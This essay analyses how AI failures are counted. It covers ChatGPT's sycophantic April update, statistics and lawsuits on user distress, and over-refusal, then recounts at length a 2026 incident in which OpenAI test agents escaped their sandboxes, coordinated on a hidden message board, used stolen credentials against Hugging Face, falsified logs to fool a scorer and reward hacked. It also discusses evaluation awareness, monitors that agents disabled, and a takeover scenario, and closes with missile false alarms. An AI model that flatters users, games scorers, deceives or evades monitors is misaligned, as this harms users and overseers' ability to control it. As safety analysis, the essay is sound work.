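The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech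 Brief*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The company then changed its release process. It promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise probably matters most, because managers had given too little weight to a correct warning from the April review. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since it depends on how much managers trust a vague complaint when the numbers look good.

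The quick withdrawal removed only the most obvious flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

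Users therefore exposed the crude fault within a weekend, but a milder one lasted for months. The April complaints came from users who were not fooled by the flattery.

### How a low rate becomes many people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first estimates of the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The second column of numbers below shows these shares multiplied by the 800 million weekly users at the time, and the third is based on the assumption that the shares have not changed since.

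| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million users | Among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The counts cover a single week, and more people would be counted over a year. When users increase from 800 million to 1.2 billion, each share has to fall by a third to keep the number of people in each row the same.

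As with the Walske limits, the choice of unit affects how rare the problem looks. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, one-seventh of its estimate for users.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. If 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the company's method caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,200 other users, it would report 0.07%, more than double the true rate. The estimate could also be too low, since some people hide their symptoms.

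Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any service with 800 million users has users in crisis, and some people planning suicide may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. To find out how much distress ChatGPT causes or worsens, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it or who use a different version.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying how ChatGPT affects its users in 2024. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, but unhappy people may also use a chatbot more. The month-long study was also far too small to detect rare harm. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania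 in a given week, there is about an even chance that none of the 981 would.

OpenAI has enough users to run a much larger comparison. If a new version raised the 0.07% rate by a fifth, an A/B test with about 600,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The two groups together would make up 0.15% of OpenAI's users in October 2025. The April test could not have detected such a change however many users it included, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

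Altman has said that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both can be true, since few people may show signs of these problems in a given week while many more could be vulnerable to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

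### Why constant use does not guarantee that harm is seen

Some of the harm builds slowly. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral while talking with ChatGPT. In a case like this, no single message has to look alarming, so a test that scores one answer at a time could miss the problem.

The harm can also improve the measures that would normally reveal a problem. Someone who comes to believe a chatbot's praise is likely to press thumbs-up and return the next day, and the April tests would have counted both as success. Passengers in a driverless car that crashes, by contrast, would not rate the ride highly.

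Conversations are private too, so outsiders learn of most cases only when a user or a family comes forward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters cannot tell from these cases how many others there were.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which is difficult because the cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million users, 1,500 are planning suicide. The detector would find 1,350 of them, but it would also flag 9,985 people who are not. With 1.2 billion users, reviewers would face 13.6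 million flagged people each week, 88% of them flagged by mistake. OpenAI has few human reviewers, and they cannot keep pace with the disturbing messages they have to read, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

OpenAI must also decide whom to tell when it detects a danger. In 2025, it said that it might alert the police when a user threatens others, but that it did not do so for self-harm because ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private. It can notify a teenager's parent if their accounts are linked.

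Common Sense Media, a child safety group, pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often the system fails to send these alerts, or how long they take to arrive. In October 2026 the group tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Days later, Chakarian (2026) covered a report that the system had failed to alert parents, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Testers can find such failures by posing as teenagers, but only OpenAI can count how often they happen to real teenagers.

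### The lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from lawsuits. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began discussing suicide with it in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and its last replies gave instructions for a method. He died in April. After his parents sued that August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits, filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager, that blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions.

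Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states had coordinated. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not.

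The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite break-ins by its computer-using agents. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties, court orders that change how ChatGPT works, and limits on developing models that can improve themselves.

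OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, but that "no system can be perfect", and it called for rules that cover the whole industry (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

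These averages don't answer the complaint, which concerns a small minority. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes.

The states still have to prove their allegations. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common a harm is, since lawyers choose the strongest cases, but they are useful for their detail. A chat transcript contains every word the chatbot wrote, which makes it a more complete record than the engineers had at Goldsboro. However, it does not show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and a wrongful-death suit depends on that question. The states may avoid part of this problem by relying on consumer protection law, since they can argue over whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

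### Refusing too much and complying too much

A chatbot can err by refusing a proper request or by complying with a harmful one. These errors correspond roughly to the always/never dilemma. A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous may type the same words as a person planning an overdose, so a stricter safeguard that protects that person also keeps the answer from the nurse.

OpenAI has published rates of unsuitable answers. Its tests use more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each of three subjects, and its clinicians separately compared the October 2025 update of GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

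| Subject | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The testers chose conversations in which earlier models had done badly, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% failure rate on suicide by the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate would be misleading. For ordinary use, the company reported only that unsuitable answers about suicide had fallen by an estimated 65%. That could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation about suicide, 84,000 of them a week would get an unsuitable answer at the 7% rate and 4,200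 at the 0.35% rate.

The October figures include no separate rate for wrongly refused requests. One of OpenAI's tests checks only whether the model avoids producing disallowed content, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Excessive caution can also alienate users. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor, and some felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and warned that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Competition pushes a chatbot company away from caution, much as deterrence pushed generals to keep weapons ready, but Turley could see the effect of too much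 caution within weeks, when users left, and the generals could not.

Chatbots also differ from nuclear weapons in that most of their individual errors are tolerable. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, for example, the user can rephrase it. But in a conversation with someone close to suicide, one bad answer may contribute to a death.

People also disagree about which ChatGPT answers are errors, though nobody disputes whether a warhead has exploded. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Refusing to answer is not always safe, because a person in crisis may need a reply. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found that GPT-5 gave advice suited to a user's symptoms instead of a generic suggestion to call a hotline. This reduced both kinds of error, as Feaver thought better technology could do for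 weapons. But her team also found that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, while OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

### One update reaches every user

Length matters because answers in a conversation are not independent. If one answer in 1,000 endorsed a delusion and the answers were independent, a conversation of 500 answers would have a 39% chance of containing at least one endorsement. But the model receives the earlier conversation as input, so one endorsement can make the next more likely. Failures then concentrate in a few very bad conversations, which can't be seen in an average rate per message.

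The same clustering happens on a much larger scale when OpenAI updates the model. Everyone who uses the default version talks to a copy of the same model, so a fault introduced in training is present in every copy. If ChatGPT had 500 million users and one update in 20 contained a hidden fault that harmed one user in 1,000, each update would harm an average of 25,000 people. If each person's risk were independent, nearly every update would harm between 24,700 and 25,300 people, and OpenAI would soon notice. With a shared fault, on average, 19 of every 20 updates would harm nobody and the other would harm about 500,000.

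The number of conversations is therefore a misleading measure of OpenAI's experience with updates. GPT-4o held an enormous number of conversations in its first year but had only five major updates of this kind. If April's was the only bad one, the observed failure rate is one in five, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. That is about as uncertain as the estimates engineers could make from a handful of B-52 crashes.

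In a staged deployment, a company releases a system to growing numbers of users while watching for failures. This can limit how many people a bad update reaches. OpenAI's A/B test in April was a small first stage, but it could not stop the update because the company was watching for the wrong thing. Sharing one model does make repairs quick, as it did for Waymo, and OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone in about a day.

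Another safeguard is to use systems with different faults. Brooks broke out of his delusion with help from Gemini, a chatbot made by Google. His case is only one example, and competing models may well share many weaknesses, since companies train them in similar ways. But a second copy of the ChatGPT model would have been more likely than Gemini to agree with the first.

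## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

Copies of one model can also work together. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a long task with little human direction. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning a serious failure that comes early enough for people to prevent a worse one.

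### Exercises that nobody could solve

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI uses the exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models this way. To keep the agents away from real targets, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. But many sandboxes fetched software from the same internal service.

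According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The company also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers get. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to go out of bounds.

In May, during an earlier training run, an agent that needed a missing file had left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Agents also found flaws in the service that let them reach the internet. Their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

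*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched that week used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

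On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in, and hundreds more joined within hours. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 of the systems that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they also opened five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing services. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

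### Fooling a scorer that did not exist

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise, which took them under four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) shorter summary of the investigation. But they had also read the public paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would search their logs and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating.

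They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents ended their own runs so that others could see how it responded. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. An agent could have submitted its flag on the first evening and passed.

The investigators could trace motives because these models write out their reasoning as they work, in what is called a chain of thought. In it, many agents recognized that they were outside their assignment. One refused to take part, writing "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorization. At least 7% of the logs contained entries that an agent had falsified to make it look as if it ran one command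 while it ran another. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI traced the behavior partly to training. In some training tasks, agents had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which made them more likely to do it again. This is known as reward hacking. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they went on cooperating in settings where it had not provided one.

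Knowing the motive helps predict what agents will do next. If they had wanted the answers, hiding the answers better would remove the temptation. Agents that want to satisfy a scorer could be tempted by any graded task, and AI companies grade most of the tasks they train on.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents and the quality of the company's response, and could redact anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The logs were so long that they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read much of them. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. They acknowledge considering that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the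 forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought the terms far too restrictive and wanted AI companies to give investigators the same kind of access as the federal transport safety board gets.

### Who knew, and who told

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
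| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to agents on the hacking test, but advised against stopping it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced a break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Investigated a new alert and connected it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Described the message board at a security conference |
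| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published detailed reports |

The public learned of the break-in three days after it ended, and who was responsible five days after that. Detailed reports followed another five weeks later. By contrast, the public did not see Parker Jones's memo on the 1961 Goldsboro crash, which described how little had prevented one bomb from exploding, until 52 years after the crash.

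Part of the difference is that the agents had a victim outside the company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had touched its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. When a bomb falls in a field, no other organization has the evidence to contradict the Air Force. OpenAI's agents also broke into its own research systems, and the company could have kept that to itself if Hugging Face had not been attacked too.

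OpenAI was also slower to disclose the earlier warnings than the attack. Its 21 July statement did not mention the message board, which its staff had begun shutting down the day before. Forlini notes that even the August report left out the agents' exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues summarize the prompt, which allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

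The staff who investigated the June alert had found the message board and the agents' use of the service to get around the network limits. OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling the crash a week later did not realize the board was important. OpenAI's safeguards had given a correct warning two weeks before the attack, but nobody with the authority to act on it understood it.

### One failure or seven hundred?

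The attack involved seven hundred agents, but it counts as roughly one event when estimating how often OpenAI's models fail. By the afternoon of 11 July nearly every agent active on the board had joined in, and most were copies of one model reading the same messages. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of comparable tests OpenAI has run, which it has not published.

The smaller incidents give a better idea of how often companies lose control of their agents. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to the state's lawsuit. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third of the total if both figures count the same kind of event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to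 cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR wants companies to log every such event and let independent researchers examine the worst. In 1959, Carl Carlson at Sandia similarly wanted the armed services to report every weapon accident.

The break-in is stronger evidence than the nuclear near misses, but of a less severe failure. The bomb at Goldsboro did not explode, and engineers still disagree about how close it came. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out an unauthorized attack, which showed that they were capable of one and would try it. The harm was limited because they were trying to pass a test. The attack does not show how similar agents would behave if a goal required them to do lasting damage.

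In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay written after the investigation, Cotra (2026) judged the incident to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, which mostly involved single agents editing test files. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it and gradually gain control of the company's work. She also fears this may be the last clear warning, because these agents made little effort to hide from people and future ones might try harder.

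A commenter on the essay offered a simpler reading: the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and secrecy and teamwork happened to help. Both readings fit the logs. They differ over whether agents would acquire longer-term aims of their own, and the July evidence on this is thin because the agents' projects all led back to the exercise. There is also no agreed scale for placing an event "halfway" to a takeover, but Cotra's narrower point about hiding does not depend on such a scale. The agents falsified their logs to fool a scorer, and the investigators were reading some of the same logs.

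### Repairs and a lawsuit

OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused part of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It moved risky tests into more isolated sandboxes and began training models to stop and ask for help when a task is broken. It now requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. If a monitor raises a severe alarm, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June.

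OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is an easy test, because OpenAI used this incident during its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. An incident that the monitors' designers had never seen would be a better test.

OpenAI also reports that, during the exercises, agents can be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they run with the software and instructions that customers get. This suggests that ordinary use was much safer than the test. It also means that the company took its greatest risks in tests meant to make its products safer, much as the Air Force had its accidents while keeping weapons ready to prevent a war.

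On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped and misled the public about its safeguards. The suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on the older idea of a public nuisance, an activity that endangers a community. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

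OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR's list of incidents supports the claim that the problem is shared across major AI companies, but other companies' failures do not rebut the charge that OpenAI withheld its own.

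California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state is also asking for court orders changing how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost OpenAI far more.

### How to tell whether later models have improved

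OpenAI's hundredfold result compares different instructions, so it does not show whether newer models behave better. A developer could test this by putting each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measuring the share of scenarios in which it uses credentials or files from outside. The sandbox has to be weakened because a sound one would give the model few opportunities to misbehave, and the share would stay near zero whatever the model was inclined to do. The test might find, for example, that an older model went outside in 40% of scenarios and its successor in 3%.

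That would be a thirteenfold improvement, too large to be luck in a test of any reasonable size. But the figure would be a rate per opportunity, like the Walske limit per accident, and wouldn't measure how often a model meets a weak sandbox in practice. If 10,000 agents met the same weakness, about 4,000 would use it at the old rate and 300 at the new one. The figure also wouldn't account for agents sharing discoveries. In July a single agent started the message board that 1,200 others later used. For an even chance that none of 10,000 agents would take the first step, the rate would have to be about one in 14,000.

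The model might also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The agents in July reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, and a model that does this may behave differently when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested, even though suspicion does not necessarily make a model behave well. If a model gets through 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03%, provided it behaves the same way in real use. But if it suspects a test in 95% of cases and always behaves well when it does, only the other 500 cases are informative, and the limit rises to 0.6%, which is 20 times higher. Those 500 cases may not resemble real use either, since they are the ones the testers managed to disguise.

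Nuclear engineers do not have this problem, because the plastic film in a weak link melts at the same temperature in a laboratory oven as in a burning bomber, so test results carry over to accidents. AI developers also cannot assume that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The agents in July knew they were being tested, and their theories about how the test was scored led them to attack a real company.

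### Why a billion ordinary uses may not help

Developers could watch real use, which is plentiful, instead of running artificial tests. This works for failures that occur in ordinary sessions, such as flattery or wrong answers, but works badly for behavior that appears only when the stakes are high. Suppose one session in a billion gives a model a real chance to do something catastrophic, and the model takes it 10% of the time. At 100 million sessions a day, the model would get such a chance about every ten days and would probably cause its first catastrophe within about ten weeks. The billions of earlier sessions would provide almost no evidence about the 10%, because almost none of them gave the model such a chance. Some researchers conclude that AI developers will face a "first critical try", which they have to get right without practice.

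The July incident partly supports this worry and partly eases it. OpenAI did not foresee the attack from earlier tests, but smaller versions of the same behavior had appeared for two months before it. High-stakes bad behavior may often follow milder versions that developers can find and correct. Developers would not get this warning if a model held back until it had a good chance of succeeding, but the July logs contain no evidence that those agents were doing so.

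Developers have responded mainly by relying less on staged tests and more on monitoring a model's reasoning during actual work. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs this way and found that serious forms of unauthorized communication had been rising during training. The method depends on models writing down what they intend and on the monitors staying on. In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

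The other answer is to build sandboxes that contain a model regardless of its goals. OpenAI is having its own models continuously attack its sandboxes to find weaknesses before other agents do. If a model breaks out, that is clear evidence of a flaw, whether or not the model knows it is being tested. A failure to break out is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because it counts only if the model tried as hard as the agents did in July.

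## False alarms in missile warning, and AI in nuclear command

The missile warning network runs constantly, and many of its mistakes are discovered quickly. In both respects it is more like a chatbot or a driverless car than a warhead. In the US network, satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and ground radars track missiles in flight. During the Cold War, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combined the readings and sent the results to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so a false signal in one should not appear in the other.

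Missile warning has its own always/never dilemma. It has to catch every real launch, but sensors sensitive enough to do so also react to harmless things. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up the moon rising over Norway and reported it as dozens of Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

### Four serious alerts in 18 months

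The best public count of false alarms is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). When sensors detected something, duty officers at the main command posts conferred by phone. If a threat seemed possible, a second conference brought in senior officers and began steps to protect the bombers. A third would have brought in the president.

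| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| To evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences, almost seven a day, dealt with changes to the sensors and with detections that plainly posed no threat, so calling them false alarms would be an exaggeration. The 147 evaluations of possible threats, about one every four days, are a better measure.

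Four alerts went further. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. In November 1979, test data caused an alert. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused an alert. NORAD estimated that faulty computers and communications equipment also sent false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980.

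### Test data, a faulty chip and sunlight

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and the president's flying command post took off without him. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers then looked at the raw satellite data, checked with the radar stations, and found no sign of an attack. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because tensions were low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

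Software that simulated a Soviet attack had entered the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but that was never certain. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter held by the National Security Archive that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test center in Colorado Springs to keep test data away from the live computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

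According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The collection also repeats a famous story from the memoir of Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from waking the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates may have combined two alarms, since the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a night call to Brzezinski's military assistant about the Oregon radar alarm five weeks earlier.

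At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their planes and told them to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

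Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Even so, the flying command post for the Pacific took off.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was turning some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Engineers added a program to recognize the error if it recurred. When the error returned on 6 June, the bomber crews started their engines again. The program had not immediately identified the error, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter.

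NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and added checks on outgoing messages and a display showing staff what they were transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Bowsher (1985), the head of the audit office, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the repairs after the 1979 and 1980 alarms cost more than $16 million. False reports continued after the repairs.

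Bowsher thought American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had been in no way close to nuclear war. The senators were probably right about those days, because crews could switch off their engines and the officers had sensor data to check. But Sagan argued that the alarms could have gone worse if they had come during a crisis or a real Soviet missile test.

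On 26 September 1983, during a tense period, Soviet satellites indicated that a handful of American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Soviet engineers reportedly began checking the satellites' readings against those of a satellite in a different orbit.

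In each case, people caught the error using information that the fault had not affected. The American officers had the raw sensor data, and Petrov had an idea of what an attack should look like.

### Estimating a war that has not happened

Warning alarms are precursors, events that could be early steps toward a disaster. Engineers use precursors to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They break the path to the accident into steps, measure how often the early steps happen, estimate the chance of the later ones from similar cases, and multiply these numbers together.

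Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. That month a tire burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde's tires had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Before the crash, analysts could therefore have measured the rates of the first two steps and estimated the rates of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

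The same method cannot reliably estimate the last step in missile warning, the chance that a threat assessment conference leads to a mistaken launch. The senators' figures imply about 2.7 of these conferences a year. If one in 1,000 led to a mistaken launch, the country could expect such a launch about every 375 years. If one in a million did, it could expect one about every 375,000 years. Four conferences without a launch are too few to show which figure is closer, as with the four B-52 crashes.

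Hellman applied the method to the broader risk that nuclear deterrence fails and a major war follows. He counted 66 years of deterrence since 1955, and compared each year to a coin toss that had so far come up tails. An ordinary count of tosses leaves out how the coin landed, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it had teetered on its edge. He reasoned his way to limits on both sides:

- A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world would have had only about one chance in 1,000 of getting through 66 such years.
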